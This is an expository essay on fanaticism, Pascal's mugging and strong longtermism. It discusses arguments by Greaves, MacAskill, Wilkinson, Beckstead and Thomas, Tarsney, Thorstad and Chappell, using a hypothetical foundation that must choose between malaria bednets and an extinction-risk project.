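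The hardest number to estimate is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance is also one in a billion, the possible flaw doesn't change the total. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 10^-12 per year, so in this case correcting the flaw did not reveal a larger danger.

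Even so, the formula makes extremely small estimates hard to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If the safety argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the total probability could be that low only if the probability of disaster given a flawed argument were below 10^-37. Independent arguments can help, since all of them would have to fail. Ord and colleagues praise the collider's safety analysis for combining three.

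They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate is still 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 10^-7, a hundred times the report's figure. By contrast, doubt lowers estimates very close to 1 and hardly changes an estimate of 10%.

The same reasoning applies to a model that nearly rules out a long future. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that if this rate stayed constant, humanity would have less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, roughly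 4,000 times higher than the 0.1% rate alone implies.

### From a vast future to strong longtermism

*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in important decisions today. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people now face, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future can begin a century from now. Their benchmark for near-future good is distributing malaria bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000.

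Their first premise is that the expected number of future people is enormous. This number is an average, not a median, so high possibilities can affect it much more than low ones. A 50% chance of no future people only halves it. But if the starting estimate is 10 billion people per century for a million years, a 1% credence in a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the expected number about 100 times larger.

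Greaves and MacAskill consider futures ranging from 10^14 people, if humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest future with any credence tends to determine the expected number of people, which they think is at least 10^24 on any reasonable estimate. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives a simpler version that requires only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years the Earth stays habitable. At ten billion people per century, that gives 100 trillion expected people. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue that it "seems hubristic" to be more than 99.9% sure that humanity won't last that long.

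The second premise is that people today can affect this future predictably. Most effects of an action fade or become impossible to foresee. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it drops into a hole, where it stays. The holes stand for what they call *persistent states*, such as extinction or permanent control of the world by an artificial intelligence with fixed goals. Lowering the probability of extinction therefore has a lasting effect. Greaves and MacAskill think that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

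Both premises rely on assumptions about value, mainly that future welfare counts as much as present welfare. People who want to make lives good, but see no value in creating good lives, may not regard extinction as a great loss. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such people should still care about artificial intelligence, which could make the lives of a large future population better or worse. They also argue that people *ought* to be guided by the far future. When one option is much better than the others, requires little sacrifice and breaks no serious moral rule, they think a person ought to choose it or something nearly as good.

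Model uncertainty supports the first premise much better than the second. A small credence in a vast future raises the expected stakes, but it doesn't show that a project makes that future more likely. The foundation's project might prevent one disaster, but another could still wipe out humanity ten years later. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the objection that the evidence constrains these probabilities so little that their argument only reflects their own credences. They answer that the credences needed to defeat their argument would be unreasonable, and accept that this is contentious.

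### Where Chappell draws the line

Chappell rejects fanaticism, which sets no lower limit on how small a probability can be and still count, and is inclined to dismiss Pascal's muggers by giving their claims a vanishingly low credence. Chappell thinks scenarios of a long and safe future, however speculative, are far more credible than anything a mugger says.

In an earlier post, *x-risk agnosticism*, Chappell describes two ways humanity could become much safer. People might spread so far across the stars that no single disaster could reach them all, or well-designed artificial intelligence might help defenders more than attackers. Chappell finds neither outrageously unlikely. Chappell suggests a 0.1% to 5% risk of existential catastrophe this century, but admits that these numbers are basically made up. Chappell also rejects devoting 99.9% of the world's resources to the problem, because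 that would place too much trust in a single view.

One possible principle behind this line is that a tiny credence in a vast future would be overconfident, while a tiny credence in the mugger's promise would not. In the comments on Chappell's 2025 post, tobycrisford questioned the first half of this. In the example, person A gives the time of perils hypothesis a 10% chance and person B gives it 10^-20, so B sounds wildly overconfident. But the two can also be asked how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century if it survives until then. B can say one in 1,000. According to tobycrisford, A has to give a vanishingly small number, and so sounds overconfident on this question, because a vast future requires humanity to survive one century after another.

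Chappell suggested that A could also put the risk at one in 1,000 for the 50th century and have it halve every century after that. But the risk in the 100th century would then be about 10^-18, which tobycrisford still found implausibly low. Later that day, tobycrisford withdrew the objection. A risk of about 1/N in century N, as under Laplace's rule, never looks overconfident but still gives the future infinite expected value.

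This is too large a concession, because a risk that falls this slowly gives only about 16 expected centuries over the next billion years. A would still need another reason to expect a vast future.

The original objection fails for a different reason. A is only 10% confident in the hypothesis and can assign the other 90% to a constant risk of one in 1,000 per century. If we ignore the dangerous early centuries and assume that the hypothesis implies zero risk afterwards, A's estimate is about one in 1,100 for the 50th century and almost the same for the 100th. After 10,000 centuries it falls to about one in 2.5 million, because by then humanity's survival would have convinced A that the risk is low.

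B's position needs more explanation than A's. If B gives all the remaining credence to the constant risk, humanity would have to survive for about 4.6 million years before B thought there was a 50% chance that the danger had passed, compared with about 220,000 years for A. B could learn faster by giving some credence to a range of lower risks, but would then also have to give more credence to a long future.

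None of this shows that A's 10% is right. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests 5% or 10% for the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the writer could only appeal to subjective judgement.

Dismissing the mugger is even harder to defend by this test. Someone who turns down an offer to spare 3↑↑↑↑3 people on expected value alone needs a credence in the mugger's claim of roughly one in 3↑↑↑↑3 or less. No evidence a person could gather in a lifetime would raise a credence that low to a noticeable level, even if the mugger performed miracles. The formula for flawed arguments creates the same difficulty, because the case against the mugger would need to be almost infallible.

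Ord and colleagues address a similar worry, that their reasoning forbids dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks balance. This answer doesn't help against Yudkowsky's mugger, because even a slight difference between the two probabilities would upset the balance.

Another solution is to lower the credence in a claim faster than its promised payoff rises. If this rule applied to every large claim, it would also apply to claims about the size of the future. The credence in 10^24 future people would have to be more than ten billion times lower than the credence in 10^14, so the largest scenarios would no longer determine the average.

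The remaining reason, and the one Chappell gives, is that the long future is more credible. There are plausible ways for humanity to become safer and more numerous, and no comparable account of how a stranger could have magic powers. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but its strength depends on the size of the future. For a future of 100 trillion people, the foundation's staff need a credence above about 0.015% to put the extinction project ahead, and they can argue for one from how long other mammal species have lasted. For 10^24 people, the threshold falls to about one in 67 trillion, and they have no evidence precise enough to show whether their credence should be above or below it.

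## The view that tiny chances of enormous value should be accepted

Chappell does not accept the argument when the probabilities are as tiny as those in Pascal's mugging. Some philosophers think there is no good point at which to stop accepting it. Their view, called fanaticism, is that for every finite value v and every probability ε above zero, there is a finite value V such that an ε chance of V, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

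Expected value theory implies fanaticism, because a probability ε of gaining value V has a higher expected value than a certain gain of v whenever V is above v/ε. Many philosophers count this against the theory, and most of the few who accept fanaticism do so only because the theory requires it. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues for fanaticism from weaker assumptions.

Fanaticism doesn't specify how large V has to be. Suppose the foundation must choose between saving 250 lives for certain and a one in 100 million chance of saving many more. Someone who maximises expected lives saved would take the gamble if it could save more than 25 billion. Someone who maximises the expected square root of lives saved, as Cramer might have done, would take it only if it could save more than 2.5 × 10^18. Both are fanatics, but if a trillion lives are at stake, only the first would fund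 the extinction project.

### Dyson's Wager

In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets, and the donor is certain that the money would prevent one death from malaria. The second studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that such computers might run forever if the universe has the right structure, though it probably doesn't. If they could support conscious minds, the research might lead to infinitely many blissful lives.

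The chance that the donation makes the difference could be one in 10^100. In that case, someone who funds the research will almost certainly have let a person die without achieving anything. Expected value theory still favours the research, and would even if the bednets saved a billion people.

The argument doesn't depend on the payoff being infinite. Wilkinson assumes *stochastic dominance*, the principle that an option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. If fanaticism is true, a one in 10^100 chance of some finite number of lives is better than one life for certain. By stochastic dominance, the same chance of infinitely many lives is better still, so the donor should fund the research.

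Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong but doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, mock jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason to doubt any intuition that small chances don't matter. But they show people neglecting chances of 1%, not that multiplying value by probability gives the right answer when the probability is one in 10^100.

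The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that nobody lives long enough for gambles on tiny chances to pay off. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people choose for themselves, but replies that countless people make moral decisions, so a policy of taking long shots will eventually succeed somewhere. This is a good reply when the chance is one in a million, but at one in 10^100 it requires more independent attempts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It then works only if the universe contains an enormous or infinite number of decision-makers. Wilkinson thinks an infinite number is plausible.

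### A chain of attractive trades

The first argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades that each look sensible but together amount to a terrible gamble. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

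| Trades accepted | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | just under 1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than one in 10^21 |

Each new ticket seems better than the previous one, and the devil can keep offering trades until the chance of surviving the night is as small as he likes. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, but anyone who holds it will almost certainly die that night.

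Wilkinson gives a similar argument about saving lives and identifies the premise it depends on. *Minimal Tradeoffs* is the claim that there is some slight proportional cut in probability that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for. Together with transitivity, it implies fanaticism. Wilkinson considers this the least persuasive of the arguments, because someone who finds fanaticism absurd can deny that every trade is good.

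Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- *Recklessness*, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
- *Non-transitivity*: the theory violates transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

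The proof follows the same steps as the devil's trades. If a theory isn't timid, there is always a payoff large enough to make the next trade worthwhile. If it is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

Non-transitive theories avoid this but may leave a person open to a money pump. Beckstead and Thomas say little about them and focus on the other two.

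A timid theory has to reject at least one of the devil's trades, or something like it. Suppose it implies that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Now take a raffle with a 10% chance of winning, where a win saves 1,000 people. We change it so that a win usually saves 10,000 people, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. This looks like a great improvement. We make 1,000 such changes in total, each time multiplying the usual prize by ten and saving one fewer person in the bad case. The result is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and otherwise no one is saved. The theory implies that this is no better than the original raffle, so it must reject at least one of the 1,000 changes.

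Many timid theories also lead to extreme caution about large gains. If a theory treats ten billion happy years as close to the best possible life, someone who follows it may refuse to swap a coin toss that gives ten billion happy years on heads for one that gives 10^80 happy years on heads but an extra second of misery on tails.

Recklessness has different problems. A reckless theory implies that for any prize, there is a larger one worth choosing instead even at a probability of 1/2, then a still larger one at 1/4, and so on. Combining these prizes gives a generalised St Petersburg game, which, like the original, is better than each of its possible results. The construction does not assume expected utility theory.

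Reckless theories also make any chance of an infinite payoff better than every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that can either build a utopia or keep looking for a way to create infinite value, though its people are almost sure that the search is hopeless. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as their confidence in success shrinks towards zero. Even sensible choices would have strange justifications. The main reason to avoid smoking might be that living longer slightly raises a person's chance of seeing someone discover how to live forever.

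### Gambles with the same structure

Wilkinson's second argument concerns *Scale Independence*, the principle that multiplying every payoff by the same number never changes which of two gambles is better. If saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving 100 for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving 200.

Suppose fanaticism is false because no payoff with a one-in-a-million chance is better than saving 250 people for certain. There are then two possibilities for smaller benefits that are also certain.

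A one-in-a-million chance of some large payoff may still be better than saving one person for certain. If we multiply both payoffs by 250, the sure option saves 250 people, and by assumption no payoff at one-in-a-million odds can be better than that. Scaling both payoffs equally therefore changes the ranking, which violates Scale Independence.

Suppose we reject this view and hold that no payoff at a probability of one in a million is better than even the smallest sure good. Then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no payoff at the lower one is better than even the smallest payoff at the higher one. A chance of saving 10^(10^10) people would be no better than a slightly higher chance of curing one headache. Nobody can measure probabilities precisely enough to use such a theory near that point.

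Critics can reject Scale Independence, as people who cap utility do. Wilkinson replies that value, unlike money, cannot become less valuable as the total grows. If we count each life equally, the thousandth adds as much as the first. But a critic can accept this claim about outcomes and still be more cautious about gambles when the numbers are large. Wilkinson's better reply is that a scale of value has no natural unit. The same outcome can have a value of 1 or 250, depending on the unit, so a rule that treats large numbers differently needs some further fact about which outcomes count as large. A critic could supply one by counting lives, but this would make the theory more complicated.

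### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The next argument, from Wilkinson, is that people who reject fanaticism face a version of an old objection in population ethics. The objection is to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average happiness. On that view, whether a couple should have a child may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects the average. This seems absurd, since the couple can't change anything that happened in ancient Egypt.

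If the value of the world is capped, a happier past brings the total closer to the cap, so it can change which present gamble is better. One could avoid this by accepting *Background Independence*, the principle that adding the same known outcome to both options never changes their ranking. But uncertainty about the past can still change the ranking.

Beckstead and Thomas have a related argument about distant galaxies. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) gives a short proof, illustrated here with a die. The choice is between adding one happy life for certain and taking a gamble that adds seven happy lives if the die shows a six and none otherwise. The same die determines how many people live in a distant galaxy, which neither option can affect.

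| The die shows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the distant galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Total with the sure life | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Total with the gamble | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

With the sure life, the total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. With the gamble, the possible totals are the same except that 7 replaces 6, so the gamble is better by stochastic dominance. A die with a million sides gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives. Someone who would refuse that gamble in an otherwise empty universe has to accept it in this one.

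Wilkinson's version avoids the odd assumption that a distant population depends on the same die as the gamble. What happened in Egypt is independent of the choice, but the uncertainty about its value has to be very wide, like a stretched version of the Agnesi game. For any target for the total value of the world, the sure life helps to reach it only if the past fell short by no more than one life, while the gamble helps if it wins and the past fell short by almost any amount. If the uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble is more likely to help for every target, so it is better by stochastic dominance. For a one-in-a-million gamble against one sure life, the spread has to be at least about a million lives.

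This may also hold in practice. Wilkinson cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has the required shape. If Tarsney is right, someone who rejects fanaticism would still have to accept many gambles with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and perhaps lower.

Wilkinson's last argument moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about. Suppose years of research could reveal exactly how good or bad life there was. Background Independence implies that someone who rejects fanaticism would judge the gamble no better than the sure life whatever the research found. Yet stochastic dominance implies that the gamble is better before the research is done. Wilkinson finds it deeply irrational to choose the gamble while knowing in advance that any discovery would change one's mind.

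### The same principles against fanaticism

Russell argues that the principles behind these arguments also count against fanaticism. The argument from distant galaxies relies on *Separability*, the idea that adding the same distant gamble to both options never changes which one is better. If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

The proof uses a St Petersburg game, W, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Games X and Y have the same probabilities but prizes of 1, 3, 7 and so on, one life fewer each time, so W is better than either. By Separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there. But we can use an extra coin to link X and Y to W. If it lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives twice W's prize minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Both games keep their original probabilities,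 and their prizes always add up to twice W's prize. Two copies of W would therefore be better than a pair of games that always produces the same total number of lives as they do.

The argument for fanaticism can still work if we restrict Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, such as the die. Russell doubts that there is a good reason for this restriction. If distant events are irrelevant because we can't affect them, it shouldn't matter whether a die or an endless series of coin flips determines them.

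The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem, because fanatics also ignore what they know they would think later. If the second of two independent generalised St Petersburg games has slightly better prizes, it is better by stochastic dominance. But once someone learns its result, they have only a finite prize, and the unplayed first game is better than any finite prize. So whatever the result, a fanatic who chose the second game will wish they had chosen the first. The principle about future learning therefore rules out fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance, which makes the argument's premises inconsistent.

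Russell repairs this argument too, with a principle that covers only finitely many possible discoveries. This principle, Background Independence and some further assumptions together imply fanaticism about either enormous goods or enormous harms. Russell ends up undecided and thinks every consistent view is strange. His criticism doesn't apply to the devil's trades or the argument from scale, because neither depends on gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The case for fanaticism now depends more on those two arguments, which Wilkinson considers weaker than the ones Russell criticises.

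### Small changes to an uncertain future

One can reject fanaticism without accepting the opposite rule, that people must refuse extreme long shots. Tarsney (2023) calls this opposite rule anti-fanaticism and argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that it is untenable.

Real decisions rarely involve a choice between a sure good and a tiny chance of an enormous one. If the foundation funds the extinction project, the money might lower the risk of human extinction from, say, 20% to 19.999999%. Only the difference between these probabilities is tiny. Someone who objects to fanaticism in this case therefore needs a rule about small differences in probability, under which a large enough sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift, whatever the stakes.

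Tarsney proves that such a rule leads to a cycle. The example below has three equally likely states of the world, and each number shows how many times someone has improved the outcome.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each option after A adds one improvement in every state and then takes four away in a single state. If a sure improvement always outweighs a one-in-three chance of a great loss, then B is better than A, C is better than B and D is better than C. But A is better than D, because it gives four improvements for certain instead of three. Nobody would apply the rule to a one-in-three chance, but with a million states each step involves only a one-in-a-million chance of loss, and the final option is still certain to be worse than the first.

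To keep the rule, an anti-fanatic must accept the cycle, deny that getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain, or deny that every outcome could be better. Tarsney thinks accepting the cycle is the most defensible option, but still a very serious drawback. The result also affects the usual alternatives to fanaticism, because a cap on utility or a cut-off for extreme outcomes can reject a gamble on a tiny chance of a vast payoff and still favour a tiny reduction in a 20% risk.

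From this, Tarsney derives only a weak version of fanaticism, which even theories that cap value can satisfy, and the derivation assumes that people can rank every pair of options. Tarsney is inclined to reject that assumption and suggests that rational people may have no settled preference between some long shots and some sure goods. They could keep choosing the sure goods and stop when, given their earlier choices, continuing would guarantee a loss. This avoids the paradox but doesn't help the foundation choose, because either grant would be permissible.

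### The mugger in the pub

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a problem for fanatics who also maximise expected value. A mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, warning that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says the brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, and needs only another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish one in time. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and, if the plague is real, the claim about the brewery a one-in-a-million chance. The chance that both are true is therefore one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion future people at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

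Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway. This cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, which is still a lot for £2, so he buys the pint. The mugger then points out that every action might affect human survival. Driving to one supermarket, for example, might cause a collision with a diplomat about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with a story in which the other supermarket is more dangerous, and suggests treating the risks as equal. The mugger replies that the risks are never exactly equal, which is the same difficulty that arose with Yudkowsky's mugger.

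In the forum discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a defender of fanaticism accepts the wager in moral decisions but thinks the mugging may be avoidable, because the mugger is trying to exploit his target. A better rule for dealing with such people might mean refusing to pay, though the defender doesn't propose a specific one. Such a rule wouldn't help with the supermarkets, where nobody is trying to exploit Pascal.

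Pascal also has a simpler reason to keep his £2: he could spend it better. At the invented rate for the foundation's second applicant, $2 lowers the chance of extinction by two in 100 trillion, which is twenty times the chance that the pint will save humanity. The malaria programme has a much lower expected value, since $2 saves only 0.0005 lives. Comparing long shots therefore gives Pascal a reason to refuse this mugger, but only because he should give the money to a more credible long shot instead.

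The choice between supermarkets is a harder problem. Pascal has no evidence about which trip is safer, so any difference between his two probabilities probably reflects the order in which he thought of the stories. He can use fanaticism to judge how much a real difference would matter, but not to find one.

### A small credence in fanaticism

A final argument is aimed at people who think fanaticism is false. The forum post *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that it makes sense for them to act like fanatics anyway, because fanaticism has some chance of being right and the stakes are much higher if it is. The post extends this to people who think morality is only a matter of their own preferences, since they could be wrong about that or about what they care about most deeply.

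Suppose the foundation's director is 99.9% confident in a theory on which the value of saving lives never exceeds 1,000 units, and gives the other 0.1% to a theory on which every life saved is worth one unit, without limit. On both theories, saving 250 lives is worth 250 units. She considers a one in 100 million chance of saving N lives. The capped theory contributes at most 0.00001 units to the gamble's expected value, and the unlimited theory contributes N/10^11. The gamble is worth more than 250 units once N passes about 25 trillion. If she were certain of the unlimited theory, the threshold would be 25 billion, so her doubt only multiplies the payoff she needs by a thousand.

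Beckstead and Thomas derive the general result from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It has three assumptions:

1. Each moral theory that a person takes seriously ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The person's own preferences also follow expected utility.
3. If every theory agrees that A is at least as good as B, the person weakly prefers A, and strictly prefers it if any theory ranks A higher.

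The person's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. If any of these functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so the person must be a fanatic.

Whether this argument begs the question depends on whom it is addressed to. Someone who ignores very small probabilities already rejects expected utility, so the second assumption takes for granted what they deny. They have the same reason to ignore a tiny credence in a moral theory as a tiny chance of a vast payoff. Someone who maximises expected utility but puts a cap on utility can't dismiss the argument so easily, because they already accept the second assumption and none of the assumptions mentions fanaticism. To keep the cap, they must give up the third assumption or give no credence to any theory without a cap.

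Even for such a person, the theorem requires each weight to be positive but doesn't determine how large it should be. Philosophers also disagree about how to compare units of value across moral theories, and the director's example assumed that a unit was the same in both theories. The theorem leads to fanaticism about creating happy lives only if no other theory cancels the effect. If the director also gave some credence to a theory on which each additional person makes the world worse, without limit, the two theories could cancel out, or she could become fanatical about preventing future lives.

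Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman think people should follow the moral theory they find most credible. The director would then follow the capped theory, but someone with 51% confidence in one theory and 49% in another would have to ignore the second completely. Others, such as Brian Weatherson, doubt there are any interesting rules about how to act under moral uncertainty.

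The argument also extends to infinite payoffs. Most people who accept its assumptions also accept principles that, together with fanaticism, imply that any increase in the chance of infinite value is better than any finite good. The director would then have to compare the two grants by their chances of leading to infinite value, and the trillion future people would matter only if those chances were equal.

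## The view that credence must be earned by evidence

Fanatics and their critics mostly argue about how to choose once they agree on the probabilities. Other writers accept the rule of expected value but dispute the probabilities that people put into it. They hold that a claim about enormous stakes should start with a very low credence, which only evidence can raise. If the credence stays low enough, the foundation can keep multiplying lives by probabilities and still fund the malaria programme.

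Thorstad and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, both defend this view. Thorstad objects to people who give a bold claim a credence such as 1% without offering new evidence for it. Karnofsky argues that donors should adjust even an honest estimate towards what they would have expected beforehand, and adjust it more the rougher it is.

### Naming rival futures

Thorstad argues that claims such as the time of perils hypothesis are implausible before anyone looks at the evidence, and that nobody has supplied enough evidence to change that. Some defenders respond to neither objection. They say that the claim deserves at least a modest credence, perhaps 1%, and that the stakes are large enough for their argument to succeed even at that credence. Thorstad calls this the *nontrivial probability gambit*.

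But anybody can do the same for any claim. Thorstad calls this the *naming game* and compares it to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. For every god who rewards belief, a critic can name one who punishes it, such as one who sends believers to hell for amusement or one who punishes all believers except those named Carol. Naming more gods who reward belief doesn't help the wager's defender, because the critic can name more who punish it. To end the game, someone has to argue that some of these gods are more likely than others.

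The foundation's staff could argue the same way. If they give a 1% credence to a safe future with 100 trillion happy lives, a critic can cancel its expected value by giving 1% to an equally large future in which a dictator, like the one in Thorstad's example, tortures everyone. The staff could then name a larger happy future and the critic a larger unhappy one, so the project's expected value would depend on who spoke last.

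Thorstad also gives a reason for starting with a low credence. Competing claims about the far future exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This means at most 10,000 of them can have a probability of 0.01% or more. People could describe far more futures than that, so nearly all of these descriptions must have very low probabilities.

This is correct, but it doesn't show which claims are improbable, and the count depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a tiny probability, but the chance that the top card is red is 1/2, because half of all orders have a red card on top. Likewise, the time of perils hypothesis covers many detailed futures.

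Thorstad's better point is that the versions of the hypothesis that make the future most valuable combine many claims. In these versions, existential risk is 10–20% this century, falls within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of that level, and then stays there without exception for a million or a billion years. Defenders usually add rapid growth in population and welfare, and a low chance that the future turns out badly. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a credence near 1%, or even near 10^-5 or 10^-15.

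The difference between a credence of 10^-5 and one of 10^-15 matters if the future is large enough. For a future of 100 trillion people, both are below the 0.015% that the extinction project needs to beat the malaria programme. For 10^24 people, the project needs only about one in 67 trillion, so a credence of 10^-5 would put it far ahead and 10^-15 would put it behind. Neither Thorstad nor the defenders offer a way to tell which of the two is right.

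### What a chain of small credences costs

The gambit may work if a defender makes it only once, since dividing an enormous number by 100 leaves an enormous number. Thorstad replies that defenders make it again and again. His book manuscript *Beyond longtermism* uses a strategy of "shedding zeroes". It starts from the claim that the best projects for the far future are many orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, then removes a few orders of magnitude with each objection. A defender who answers an objection with a 1% credence gives up two orders of magnitude.

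Suppose that the case for the extinction project depends on five claims, and that its defenders meet doubts about each one by giving it a 1% credence:

1. Existential risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.
2. The future population will be enormous.
3. The present risk is high enough, and responsive enough, for $1 million to lower it by one in 100 million.
4. Rational people should give long shots their full expected value.
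5. No other moral duty outweighs the benefit to future people.

If each claim keeps its 1% credence when the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion. For a future of N people, the project then saves N × 10^-8 × 10^-10 lives in expectation. N would have to be 2.5 × 10^20 for this to equal the malaria programme's 250.

| Claims given 1% each | Chance that all are true | Future population needed to equal 250 lives |
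|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| 1 | 10^-2 | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 2.5 × 10^16 |
| 5 | 10^-10 | 2.5 × 10^20 |
| 12 | 10^-24 | 2.5 × 10^34 |

The argument still works after one such appeal if the future holds 100 trillion people, after six if it holds 10^24, and after twenty if it holds 10^52. Thorstad thinks defenders might get away with one appeal but probably not with a dozen. This is right for the smaller futures, but a dozen appeals would not defeat an argument that starts from 10^52 people, and trillions would not defeat one that starts from Bentham's Bulldog's 2^(one quadrillion) minds. Cutting the estimated stakes by orders of magnitude therefore works only against someone who has already settled how large the stakes are.

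Multiplying the claims' separate probabilities can also understate the chance that all five are true. If people spread across the stars, humanity would become safer and more numerous, so a person who accepts the first claim might give the second a credence of 50%. The chance that all five are true would then be 50 times higher.

However, some arguments can withstand less of a reduction in probability. Greaves and MacAskill's case that people *ought* to be guided by the far future requires the best far-future options to be much better than the others. A long chain of appeals can also bring the total probability so low that even mild critics of fanaticism would ignore it. Thorstad mentions Monton's proposed threshold of 5 × 10^-16, and eight appeals at 1% each would together fall below it.

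### Chappell's reply

In the comments on Thorstad's essay, Chappell said that Thorstad had misread the original post. According to Chappell, the 1% figures were illustrations for readers who found them reasonable, and the post was meant to explain how expected value works. In particular, it was meant to warn against what Chappell now calls the "best model fallacy", which is calculating expected value using only the model that seems most likely to be true.

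Chappell also pointed out that the post had made an exception for opposing scenarios that cancel the high stakes, which covers the many-gods reply. He doesn't think Thorstad's future of endless Christmas carols is remotely as credible as the time of perils. Thorstad would agree that the carols are absurd, so both accept that relative plausibility has to settle the matter.

The remaining disagreement is about priors. Chappell finds it fairly plausible that humanity will become safe if it survives the next few centuries, and considers near-certainty that it won't the bolder claim. Chappell also objects to treating one side's priors as the default that the other side must argue against. Thorstad explained that the published work gives no probability for the hypothesis because it hadn't provided adequate grounds for one. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) argues only that high existential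 risk makes reducing it less valuable across a range of assumptions.

One commenter did offer an argument for the hypothesis. Most people don't want humanity to die out, and this may remain true for millions of years, so people will probably keep trying to lower the risk. Nobody has a similar wish for endless carols. This argument is a good reason to expect *some* fall in risk, but a much weaker reason to expect a fall by a factor of 100,000 that lasts a billion years, because people can want safety and fail to achieve it.

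Another commenter would side with Chappell against anyone whose credence in the time of perils is below about one in 10,000. Even this small disagreement would matter to the foundation. If it assigns a credence of exactly one in 10,000 to a future of 100 trillion people, and the rest to the short future that Chappell's argument allowed for, the extinction project saves about 200 lives in expectation, slightly fewer than the malaria programme.

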